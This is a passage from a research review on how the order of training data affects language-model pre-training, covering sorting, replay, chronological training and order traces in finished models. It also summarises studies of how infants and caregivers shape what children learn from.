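In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the data needs reordering. They trained models with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens. Putting the best-scoring tenth of the text first made almost no difference to the average score (37.10, compared with 37.09 for shuffling). Putting the worst tenth first and the best tenth last, with everything else shuffled in between, raised the average to 38.28, compared with 37.61 for a full sort.

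### Returning to earlier text

Forgetting may explain why the full sort did worse. Dai and colleagues tracked their models' perplexity on the lowest-scoring tenth of the text. In the sorted run, this perplexity fell quickly while the model was training on such text, then rose again in the second half of training. A full sort also fills each batch with very similar text.

They turned these observations into four rules. A run should start with low-scoring text and end with high-scoring text, return to the whole range of scores from time to time, avoid sudden jumps, and keep some variety within each batch. To keep that variety, they shuffled the sorted text within small windows. The other three rules lead to the orders below, shown for twelve texts numbered from lowest score to highest.

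| Order | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Full sort | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Folding, three rounds | 1, 4, 7, 10; 2, 5, 8, 11; 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Zig-zag, three rounds | 1, 4, 7, 10; 11, 8, 5, 2; 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Stair | 1, 2, 3; 4, 7, 5, 8, 6, 9; 10, 11, 12 |
| Saw | 1, 2, 3; 4, 7, 8, 5, 6, 9; 10, 11, 12 |

Folding takes every third text, then goes back for the ones it skipped. It jumps from text 10 to text 2 at the end of the first round, and the real models' gradients spiked at that point. Zig-zag avoids the jump by running every second round backwards. The stair and saw orders keep the full sort at both ends and fold or zig-zag only around chosen points, in this case the middle.

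In the small test, two rounds of folding scored 38.19 and the best zig-zag order scored 38.29. A hundred rounds of folding, which closely resembles shuffling, scored 36.97, slightly worse than shuffling itself. The stair and saw orders reached 38.65 and 38.78, but these are the best results from several settings, which favors them in the comparison with shuffling.

The larger test is more convincing because Dai and colleagues reused the settings they had already chosen. They trained models of four sizes on 50 billion tokens from each of two datasets. On the first dataset, the saw order beat shuffling by 2.6 points at 160 million parameters, 2.7 at 470 million, 1.2 at 1 billion and 2.4 at 1.7 billion. On the second, the leads were 1.7, 1.6, 0.6 and 1.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The lead did not steadily grow or shrink with model size on either dataset.

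Folding worked less well for Luo and colleagues. With the cosine schedule, three rounds of folding beat a full sort but did worse than shuffling. At a constant learning rate, the full sort was best. They argue that folding helps mainly by moving some good text to a time when the learning rate is still high. If so, a different schedule would avoid the problem that folding addresses.

### Mixing in ordinary text at the end

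A developer can also mix ordinary text from earlier in training into the final stage, a practice researchers call replay. Kotha and Liang reported in 2026 that replay lowered a model's final loss on the special text, compared with a final stage that used the same amount of computing on special text alone. This is surprising because the ordinary text takes up training time that could have gone to the special text.

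*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes over 250 runs that reproduced this result and then reversed it. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It was then trained on another 21 billion tokens, with mathematical text making up a fixed share of 10%, 25% or nearly 48%. The researchers varied only how they spread the mathematical text over this second period.

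With a fixed amount of mathematics, mixing it with web text means starting it earlier. If mathematics makes up a share α of all the tokens and a share γ of the final mixture, a run of T updates must introduce it at

T × (1 − α/γ)

When α is 10%, the final stage takes up the last tenth of the run if it is pure mathematics, or the last fifth if it is a half-and-half mixture. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the run, it averages 5% of its peak over the last tenth and 10% over the last fifth. The model therefore trains on the same mathematics at twice the average learning rate when the final stage is a mixture.

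Mixing gave the lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout, as Kotha and Liang had found, but pure mathematics at the end was best when the rate stayed constant. The result also reversed in this way with all three amounts of mathematics and in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters. A developer who compared the two data schedules under only one learning-rate schedule would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion for the other learning-rate schedule.

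The paper explains this with a simplified model in which the loss is bowl-shaped and some features appear only in the mathematical text. The final loss then depends on the total learning rate spent on mathematics,

R = ∫ η(t) γ(t) dt

where η(t) is the learning rate and γ(t) the share of mathematics at time t. At a constant rate, R is the same wherever the mathematics goes. It should go last, because updates on mathematics also remove noise that earlier updates left in the features it uses. With a falling rate, moving some mathematics earlier raises R, and this can outweigh the noise. Under further assumptions, the best schedule starts with web text alone, adds more and more mathematics as the rate falls, and ends with mathematics alone.

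The researchers then fixed the data and varied when the learning rate started to fall. In all 19 series of runs, the best time was well after mathematics entered the data, with the decline taking up only the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. For the main model with a sudden switch to a new mixture, it took up the last 40%. Starting to lower the rate at the switch was worse, and so was never lowering it. Bergsma and colleagues' re-evaluation curve also implies that the best place for good text depends on the learning-rate schedule.

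The mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its 64 specialised parts. A sudden switch also upset the balance of work between these parts, and a gradual change mostly avoided this.

The paper measures success mainly by the loss on new mathematical text. Under most of the better schedules, a lower loss on mathematics came with a higher loss on web text. The schedule with the lowest mathematics loss may produce a worse general model.

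### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what they put last and in how long they train.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | What came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main runs | 500 million | 10 billion | 20 | Hardest text |
| Elgaar and Amiri | 14 million to 1 billion | 300 billion | 300 to 21,000 | Commonest words, latest-learned words or most varied verbs |
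| Luo and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 20 | Best text |
| Dai and colleagues, larger test | 160 million to 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 29 to 310 | Best text |
| *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, main model | 630 million | 221 billion | 350 | Mathematics |

Sorting by difficulty differs from sorting by quality because the hardest text is often junk. Putting the hardest text last would therefore be expected to give an early benefit that fades, as happened in most of Zhang and colleagues' strictly sorted runs. Putting the best text last should help most at the end of training, provided the learning rate is still high enough.

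Luo and colleagues attribute disappointing results in earlier work to falling learning rates, and they include Zhang and colleagues among the studies that used a cosine schedule. But Zhang and colleagues report a constant learning rate of 0.0002. Their results are also mostly positive, so their study fits the argument better than Luo and colleagues suggest.

The length of training also affects the results. Elgaar and Amiri would have found little difference between their orders if they had stopped at 60 billion tokens. The difference they found later arose partly because very small models deteriorate on shuffled text at thousands of tokens per parameter. Avoiding this deterioration is a different benefit from faster learning, and it has little bearing on a model with billions of parameters.

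Most gains in average scores are between half a point and three points, and a different shuffle alone moved Olmo 3's mathematics average by 1.4 points, so experiments that run each order only once can easily misrank orders with similar scores. The clearest results, such as the dependence on the learning rate and the saw order's lead, recur across several sizes or datasets.

### Larger models

None of these experiments trained a model with more than about 3 billion parameters, and the longest used 300 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on. The trends up to 3 billion parameters are too inconsistent to predict what would happen in larger models. The differences that Elgaar and Amiri measured had almost vanished by 410 million parameters, while those that Dai and colleagues found persisted at 1.7 billion.

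Dai and colleagues estimated the effect on larger models with a formula that predicts loss from model size and the number of training tokens. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.762 with shuffled text and 2.738 with the saw order. This gain of under 1% is extrapolated from models less than a two-hundredth of that size.

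Large developers already put selected text last, so the useful experiment for them would compare ways of doing so. They could train copies of a model near the end of pre-training on the same selected text, either all at once or mixed in earlier, with a learning-rate schedule tuned for each approach. Li and colleagues ran a small version of this with their two schedules, but didn't tune either to the new data. They plan further experiments.

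Such a comparison would also need to include post-training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found that models of 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning when the learning rate was kept constant during pre-training. The learning rate schedule that looks best at the end of pre-training may therefore not produce the best finished model, and the same could be true of data order. Zhang and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work.

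The five sets of experiments also did not test whether an order that responds to the model would do better. In each set, the researchers fixed the order or its rule in advance, and nothing the model learned could change it. On small corpora, researchers have tried ordering text by its measured influence on a model, which takes some account of what that model has learned.

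## What order leaves behind: chronological training and traces in finished models

Developers can also sort web text by date. Shuffling treats pages from every year as samples of one body of text, but the web changes over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained separate 411-million-parameter models on single years of web text. The models did best on text from nearby years. On average, training on an earlier year and testing on a later one gave worse results than the reverse. People use a finished model on text newer than its training data, which is a reason to give the newest text the most weight.

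### Eight years of the web in order

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, compared two models with 6 billion parameters at the French AI laboratory Kyutai. Both trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. One model trained on its text in random order, while the other trained on snapshots in yearly order from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the run. At the end of each year's text, the researchers copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate over 30,000 updates, which gave them a finished model for every year.

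They then built 7,167 questions from Wikidata, a public database, about facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. For example, the coach of the Charlotte Hornets basketball team was James Borrego in 2019 and Charles Lee in 2024. Each question specifies a year, and many of the wrong choices are correct for nearby years, so knowing which names go with the team isn't enough. About three quarters of the questions for 2024 concern sports teams, their coaches or awards.

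The date-ordered and shuffled models scored about the same on general tests by the end of training, although the shuffled model had been ahead for roughly half the run. They differed much more on recent facts. On four-choice questions about 2024, the date-ordered model answered 38.6% correctly, while the shuffled model fell almost to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 also got worse as the questions became more recent. Larger versions of the same model scored higher overall but declined in the same way.

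The shuffled model probably had enough recent text. If its tokens were spread evenly over the five years it covered, it was trained on about 500 billion from each year, more than the date-ordered model was. Fabre and colleagues suggest that repetition favours older facts, because a page from 2015 that stays online appears in many snapshots. This fits the next-token objective, which rewards matching the frequencies in the text.

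The date-ordered model forgot some older facts as it gained recent knowledge. It scored 34.1% on questions about 2018 and 32.4% on questions about 2020. The training settings make some forgetting likely. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.025, AdamW averages over about 40,000 updates, while a year's text took about 75,000. By this calculation, an update would keep about 15% of its weight after one more year of text and practically nothing after five. The model still did better than chance on questions about 2018, perhaps because later snapshots contain many older pages.

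Fabre and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, half the text in the last 30,000 updates came from 2020. This helped slightly with older multiple-choice questions but lowered accuracy for 2021 to 2025. In the second, they averaged the parameters of the yearly models, either equally or with about half the weight on the last one.

| Accuracy on questions about | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
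|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final date-ordered model | 34.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Average, half the weight on the last model | 32.3% | 31.7% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| Equal average | 29.7% | 26.9% | 25.2% | 24.6% | 23.7% |

Both averaged models did worse than the final model, even on the oldest questions. Averaging had helped in Luo and colleagues' sorting experiments, but the versions they averaged were saved over a much shorter stretch of training.

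The comparison between the two orders is flawed because the models were trained on text from different years. The shuffled model existed before the project began, and its text covered only 2020 to 2024, while the date-ordered model's text also included two earlier years and 2025. Pages from 2025 still discuss 2024, which probably helped the date-ordered model with questions about that year. The extra text can't explain the whole pattern, however, since each yearly model did best on the year just before its own text ended.

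Date order also seems to have put better text later in training. When the researchers finished training the 2021 model on text from 2024 instead of 2021, its score on general tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. The date-ordered model may therefore have caught up on these tests partly because it was trained on the better text last.

The model's recent knowledge was also patchy. When it had to write out the answers for 2024, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half.

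### Ordered facts are quicker to replace

Web snapshots from different years overlap, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of date order. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) avoided this problem by generating biographies of 25,000 fictional people, and more for their larger models. Each person has a fixed birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer that changes fairly often, and an employer's city. Each appears 1,000 times between 2000 and 2024. In one record, for example, John Ivy Bi works at Under Armour in 2010.

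Researchers trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million parameters on the same records, either shuffled or with each person's records in date order. The date-ordered models did well on the latest period and poorly on earlier ones. In each of five passes through the data, the smallest date-ordered model learned each period and then forgot it. The model of the same size trained on shuffled records answered questions about all periods reasonably well, even during the first pass.

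Zhao and Zhu then taught the finished models new facts, for example that Bi worked at PepsiCo in 2020, not Google. They trained a small set of added parameters on the new sentence until the model gave PepsiCo a higher probability than Google. The table shows the median number of update steps these corrections took.

| Parameters | Records with years: date order | Records with years: shuffled | Records without years: date order | Records without years: shuffled |
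|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 53 | 73 | 51 | 88 |
| 350 million | 55 | 90 | 50 | 116 |
| 682 million | 54 | 87.5 | 49 | 118 |

The date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than the shuffled models to correct a fact, and 29% to 54% fewer to learn a fact about a new person. They took about 50 steps to correct a fact regardless of size, whereas the larger shuffled models took longer than the smallest one. Zhao and Zhu attribute this to the larger shuffled models being more confident in the old answer.

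They also derive a formula for the number of steps:

steps ≈ D₀ / (η × A × ‖g₀‖₁)

D₀ is the difference in log-probability between the old answer and the new one before the update. The learning rate is η, and ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the initial gradient for the new answer. A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.91. The date-ordered models' gradients were about 2.5 times as large on average, so each step took them further. These models didn't consistently start closer to the new answer.

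The formula is less accurate for some individual pairs. For the smallest models with dated records, the date-ordered model had a 3% larger D₀ and a gradient twice as large. According to the formula, it should have needed about half as many steps, but it needed 27% fewer.

### Why a model can ignore the year

Every record in one version of the data begins with its year, yet the model trained in date order fails on questions about earlier years. Zhao and Zhu explain this by considering how much the year helps prediction within a short stretch of training. Suppose one stretch has only records in which Bi works at Google. A model that ignores the year can still give Google a probability of one, so using the year wouldn't improve its prediction. If shuffling mixes these records evenly with later ones in which he works at PepsiCo, a model that ignores the year can at best give each employer a probability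 of one half. Its loss is then 0.69 nats per record, which it could avoid by using the year.

For a given stretch, the value of the year is

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = I(V; Y | F)

F is the person and attribute, V is the answer, and Y is the year. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the answer when the person and attribute are already known. Zhao and Zhu found it was close to zero for stretches of the date-ordered data.

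Using the year lowers the average loss over the whole corpus by the same amount whatever order the data is in. But each update depends only on the current batch, and when the data is in date order, using the year lowers the loss on almost none of the batches.

A developer can combine the two approaches, as Zhao and Zhu did when they shuffled the records from before 2021 and kept later ones in date order. The resulting model answered questions about both periods well, and it needed 16% to 44% fewer steps per update than a fully shuffled model. They also continued training Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on records arranged this way. A version trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many steps as this one to correct a fact, and the original model needed 1.3 times as many.

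These invented biographies are much tidier than ordinary text. They use about fifty sentence patterns for each attribute, every person appears equally often, and when someone changes jobs, the old employer disappears from the records. On the web, some people appear once and others many times, and outdated pages stay online. Fabre and colleagues' model seems to have kept more of the past, perhaps for that reason, but they didn't measure how quickly it could learn new facts. The biographies contain little besides facts about people, so they also can't show how date order affects skills such as reasoning or arithmetic.

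### The order in which skills appear

The order in which a model reads text differs from the order in which it learns things. The first batches of a shuffled run may already contain translations, sums and repeated phrases, but the model learns to handle them at different points in training.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that models pick up skills in a stable order during pre-training, with simple skills before the more complex ones that depend on them. They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using versions saved roughly every 20 billion tokens over up to the first trillion tokens of training. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 were combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

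The researchers counted a skill as learned at the first saved version of a model that correctly answered more than a fixed share of the questions testing it, 80% in the main comparison. Copying came early in every model, followed by changing letters to capitals, changing word forms, and then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder and combined tasks mostly came last. The researchers compared the order for each of the 45 pairs of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Two models from the same developers had a correlation of 0.87, even though one was trained mainly on natural language and the other with much more code.

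The agreement depends on how the researchers define learning. If a skill counts as learned once a model reaches a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations drop substantially. Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach that point early without being able to do the task, which is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold. But with a fixed threshold, skills that a model never learns all tie for last place, which raises the measured agreement between models that fail at the same tasks.

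Combined skills sometimes appeared before one or both of their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than either part. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3, all of which involved naming the first letter of a word.

If models learn things in a stable order even when their training data is shuffled, that order can't come from a planned sequence of easy and hard text. Earlier work reviewed by Liu and colleagues suggests that models tend to learn simpler patterns before complex ones, for example predicting from one or two preceding words before using longer contexts.

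The order of the text can still change when a skill appears. In Fabre and colleagues' experiment, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, jumped once the models could answer by choosing a letter. This happened at about 200 billion tokens in the shuffled run and 400 billion in the date-ordered run. The early text in the two runs also differed in age and probably in quality, so date order may not be the only cause of the delay.

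### Similar scores, different answers

Two runs can learn skills in the same order and still produce different models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All used the same 300-billion-token collection. The seed changed both the starting parameters and how the data was shuffled, which determined which documents shared a training sequence.

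Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds for nearly all runs. It started to improve after about 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens, and most of the learning happened over the next 9,000 updates. Each model size also went through much the same phases at similar times, as Elgaar and Amiri found across sorted and shuffled runs.

Individual answers varied much more between runs than the scores did. The researchers compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, two runs would then give the same answer to about five questions in eight. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, early in training, when the models may all have been making the same mistakes.

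In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, loss spiked and accuracy fell sharply, while the other eight remained stable. The unstable runs' parameter statistics began to look unusual well before their test scores dropped, but the researchers could reliably predict a run's final performance only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 updates.

Each seed changed both the initial parameters and the data order, so these runs can't show how much of the variation came from the order. Researchers could separate the two by starting several runs from the same parameters and changing only the shuffle. Because the seeds disagreed, a claim about how data order affects particular answers needs several runs for each order.

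### Traces of order in a finished model

Order also leaves a trace in the parameters themselves. *Commutator Memory* (2026) analyses what happens when a developer trains a model on two sources, A and B, and then swaps their order. For one small step of size η on each source, the difference between the final parameters is approximately

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients at the start, and H_A and H_B describe how those gradients change as the parameters move. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the difference. In the earlier one-parameter example, with A as the target 0 and B as the target 1, a step size of 0.1 gives a difference of 0.01, which matches the results of 0.1 and 0.09.

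Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for such traces in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in six stages, each on questions and answers about different famous people. They replaced the real names with made-up ones so the model couldn't use what it had learned about these people in pre-training. The researchers then asked the model what each name meant, a question that hadn't appeared in training, and recorded the activations.

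When the researchers averaged the activations for each stage and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six points lay on a nearly straight line in training order. A linear probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the activations, could distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names with over 90% accuracy, even when it had not been trained on those names. It was less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring stages, particularly early ones.

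A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to report which stage a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of new names. The model can evidently learn to use this information, but it may not do so in ordinary use.

When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier stages, its names moved to the most recent end of the line. Tripling the number of passes in a stage also moved its names further in that direction, so the signal in the activations reflects the amount of training as well as its recency. Probes did no better than chance when the researchers mixed all the names from the start. Most of the signal remained when they matched the two stages on the size of the activations or the model's confidence.

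Mixing the data afterwards didn't remove the trace either. After 30 passes through all six sets of names in random order, a probe could still tell first-stage names from last-stage ones with about 63% accuracy. The probe is unlikely to be detecting only how recently the model trained on each name, since by then it had trained on all of them equally recently.

The trace is much weaker for individual training examples. In another experiment, every name appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed that signal completely. The model seems to encode much more about when it learned about a person than about when it was trained on a particular sentence.

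These results come from fine-tuning on sharply separated sets of names, whereas pre-training usually shuffles its text. But ordinary pre-training leaves traces too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that models memorise more of the text that comes later in training, and that finer details of the order can also be detected, even from text the models generate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction they found already exists in the pre-trained model, because separate fine-tuning runs with different names produced nearly parallel lines. They leave open whether it would appear in a model trained from scratch, and whether researchers could use it to recover the order of pre-training data.

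## Studies of children: how learners and caregivers shape the input

A child's experience is very different from a shuffled corpus. Her body limits what she can see and reach, and those limits change as she grows. She also chooses where to look, what to pick up and what to ask about. Other people decide what to show her, what to say to her and, later, what to teach her at school.

These influences are hard to separate in everyday life. When a toddler picks up a cup and her father says "cup", she hears the word then because her hands can grip the cup, she preferred it to the spoon, and he chose to name it. Experiments can separate these influences, but usually only for a few minutes and with tasks much simpler than language.

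### What a baby can see and reach

*The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which infants aged 1 to 24 months wore head-mounted cameras at home. The recordings show that infants see little of the room around them. A crawling baby sees only the floor and has to stop and sit up to see a face.

Infants under three months old had a face in view for about 15 minutes of each recorded hour, mostly close up and from the front. By the first birthday this had fallen to 6 minutes. Older infants began to see other people's hands often, and in 80% of cases the hands were doing something with an object. Newborns see poorly and can hardly move, so their view depends largely on what adults put in front of them, which is often the adults' own faces.

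The recordings are also very repetitive. Only two or three people accounted for over 80% of the images with faces. Mealtime scenes for infants aged 8 to 10 months were cluttered, but spoons, bottles, bowls and sippy cups appeared often, while jugs and salad tongs were rare. A baby's view consists largely of near-copies, which Olmo 3's developers took great trouble to delete from their web data.

Smith and colleagues suggest three ways this repetition might help. Infants may learn about the few common things and ignore the rest. Familiar objects may make it easier to pick out an unfamiliar one beside them. Or the changing background may help the infant learn which features matter. If all her cups are green, she might identify cups by their colour, but not if she also sees many green things that aren't cups. The names of the most common mealtime objects are typically among the first nouns that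 children learn, which fits all three ideas but would also fit a simpler one, that parents talk most about the things they use most.

After their first birthday, toddlers handle objects a lot. Because their arms are short, an object they hold looks large and hides the clutter behind it. Their heads stay still, the view often lasts about four seconds, and an adult who is watching tends to name the object. Smith and colleagues think this may be a major reason children learn names faster in their second year. Children hear more names at 18 months than at 10 months, and it is clearer which object each name refers to.

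They call this sequence a curriculum because the infant's growing abilities open and close "gates" to different kinds of experience. Close-up faces come first, then a few common objects, then objects in the hand. Nobody plans this order, whereas people do plan the curricula used to train language models. The infant doesn't choose the order the way she chooses a toy, since she can't decide when she will be able to crawl. But her own state affects what she sees next, so she has more control than a model in shuffled pre-training. Dupoux and colleagues also describe "a kind of curriculum" in early life, in which blurred sight and muscles that move together limit how much an infant has to learn at once.

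Smith and colleagues list the separate question of whether the order matters as unanswered. The most suggestive evidence comes from people born with cataracts. An infant with normal sight sees faces for about 15 minutes of each waking hour, which at 12 waking hours a day comes to about 270 hours in her first three months. People who had their cataracts removed as early as four months after birth missed those hours. They have permanent difficulty with configural face processing, which depends on how the features of a face relate to one another. This ability matures only in adolescence, so the damage shows up years after the operation, and it persists despite a lifetime of seeing faces.

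One explanation is that the brain changes more easily in the first months. Another, from Smith and colleagues, is that a child who starts to see at four months soon sits up and reaches for things, so she never gets the same long run of close-up faces. On that account, the experience might still have its effect later if someone could provide it. These cases suggest that early experience can have a lasting effect, but they can't show what would happen if an infant got all the same experiences in a different order, because cataracts block everything she would see, including faces.

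### Looking away

Young infants choose mainly by looking at something or looking away. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) tested whether this choice depends on how predictable events are. They showed 42 infants aged 7 to 8 months a screen with a box that opened repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. The chance of seeing the toy differed between sequences, and each sequence ran until the infant looked away for a second.

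To measure predictability, the researchers used a simple statistical model that watched the same events. It starts by expecting a toy and an empty box equally and then counts what happens. If an event has occurred n times in N openings, the model gives it a probability of

(n + 1) / (N + 2)

The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, like a language model's loss on one token. The researchers measured it in bits, using logarithms to base 2. After ten openings that all revealed the toy, seeing it an eleventh time has a probability of 11/12 and a surprise of 0.13 bits. An empty box has a surprise of 3.6 bits.

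Infants were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits of surprise, a probability of about 42%. The effect was small and only just statistically significant in the first experiment, where a rise of one standard deviation in squared surprise increased the chance of looking away by 5%. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each. There the increase was 43% when the statistical model predicted each toy from the one before it. That model also explained the infants' behaviour better than one that only counted how often each toy appeared, so the infants were probably learning which toy tended to follow which.

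Kidd and colleagues had to discard more than a fifth of the trials, mostly because the eye-tracker lost track of the infant's eyes, and their analysis didn't account for differences between individual infants. They also measured attention rather than learning, so they leave open whether infants learn faster, or more, by looking at moderately surprising things.

*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* argues that a child who always looked at the most surprising thing could get stuck watching the pattern of raindrops. Similarly, a rule that picked high-loss text would favour lottery numbers. A preference for moderate surprise avoids this problem, but it is crude, because an event can stay moderately surprising for ever without the child learning anything from it.

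Information gain is a better measure than surprise of what there is to learn. It measures how much an event changes the learner's estimates, and is often calculated as the divergence between the estimates before and after. Suppose an infant watches a box that contains a toy half the time. Under the statistical model above, the first toy has a surprise of 1 bit and an information gain of 0.28 bits. After 100 openings, 50 of them with a toy, the next toy still has a surprise of 1 bit, but its information gain is only 0.007 bits. A learner who follows information gain would leave at that point, while one who follows surprise would keep watching.

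Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, calculated several such measures for each event in a task where a cue on a screen predicted where a target would appear. Surprise, the predictability of the sequence and progress in learning all helped explain how fast 8-month-olds moved their eyes, how long they looked and when they stopped watching. Information gain was the strongest predictor. This could also explain the earlier results, since infants can learn little from a box that never changes or from one that changes at random.

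Infants may learn where in a sequence to expect useful information. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* describes a task in which the first few events of every sequence were the most useful for predicting the rest. The researchers concluded that infants learned this over several sequences and came to give the later events less weight.

However, not every measure of complexity has this effect. In *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a picture affected looking time only in older infants, not in younger infants or toddlers. Edges measure visual detail, and a detailed picture may still be entirely familiar. A preference for what is learnable would depend on what the child already knows, which the number of edges doesn't measure.

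### Asking by pointing

Infants can get information from other people by pointing. Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014), in *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, tested whether 16-month-olds learn more about the things they point at. An experimenter held up two unfamiliar objects, waited until the infant pointed at one, and then showed once what to do with either that object or the other. For example, she brushed her hair with one object. Ten minutes later, she gave the infant each object and asked to be shown how it worked.

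The 16 infants in this experiment copied 40.6% of the actions on objects they had pointed at and 12.5% of those on the others. They had watched both kinds of demonstration almost all the time (98.9% and 97.0%), so a difference in attention can't explain the result. In *Domain general learning*, by contrast, 9-month-olds looked more at a pattern when a person directed their attention to it than when a moving rectangle did, but didn't learn it significantly better. Looking time is therefore an uncertain guide to how much an infant learns.

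Perhaps the infants learned less about the other object because the experimenter had ignored their pointing. A second experiment tested this with 34 more infants. Half always saw a demonstration with the object they pointed at. The others saw one object at a time and could not choose. The first group copied 26.0% of the actions and the second 12.2%, which suggests that responding to infants' pointing helps them learn, rather than that ignoring it hinders them.

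These percentages come from very small counts, 13 actions against 4 in the first experiment and 16 against 8 in the second. The second result was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. In the usual two-tailed test, its p-value would be about 0.08. The infants who chose also got the objects that interested them more, and Begus and colleagues accept that the cause could be either the interest or the act of choosing.

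Other studies make it more plausible that infants point in order to learn. Begus and Southgate had found earlier that infants of this age pointed less at unfamiliar objects when the experimenter had just called common objects by the wrong names. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* reports that 12-month-olds pointed more when the adult's response told them something new than when the adult merely shared their interest. Infants also tend to gain more vocabulary later if adults follow their pointing, according to *Dialogic Book-Sharing as a Privileged Intersubjective Space*. That is a correlation, and parents who follow their baby's pointing probably differ from other parents in many ways.

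### Giving one learner another's choices

The yoked design separates the effect of choosing from the effect of the material. One person chooses the material, and a second, the yoked learner, gets the same material in the same order. If the first person learns more, the material can't be the reason.

Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, used this design with 180 university students. The students saw circles with a line across them, called "antennas", and learned which of two television channels each one received. The answer depended on one feature, such as the circle's size, in the easier version, and on both the circle's size and the line's angle in the harder one. One group designed the antennas whose channel they wanted to know, a second saw randomly generated antennas, and a third saw antennas designed by someone in the first group. Each student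 had eight rounds of 16 examples, each followed by a test.

The students who designed their own antennas were more accurate than both other groups in both versions, though they averaged only 75% in the harder one. The yoked students did no better than those who saw random antennas, so the chosen antennas were more useful than random ones only to the students who designed them.

This is surprising, because many of the chosen examples were good. The most informative antennas are close to the boundary between the two channels, and the students gradually learned to design them. Students who designed antennas closer to the boundary scored higher, with correlations between distance and accuracy of −0.42 in the easier version and −0.80 in the harder one. The yoked students did not benefit from having more informative examples. In the easier version, those with the most informative examples tended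 to do worse, although this trend just missed significance.

In *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis explain this by how well an example suits the learner's current guess. Suppose someone thinks that large antennas receive channel 2 but isn't sure where "large" begins. She designs two antennas of nearly the same size, one on each side of her guess, and learns from the answers whether the boundary lies between them. A yoked student who thinks the angle determines the channel learns almost nothing from the same two antennas at that point. If the same is true of other kinds of learning, an order that suits one learner won't necessarily suit another, even if it contains all the right examples.

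The rival explanation is that people pay more attention when they are in charge. The 2010 experiment doesn't rule this out, because the students who designed antennas could take as long as they liked over each one, while the others saw each one for a quarter of a second before the answer appeared. The benefit varied with the quality of the choices, which favours the first explanation, but more attentive students may also make better choices.

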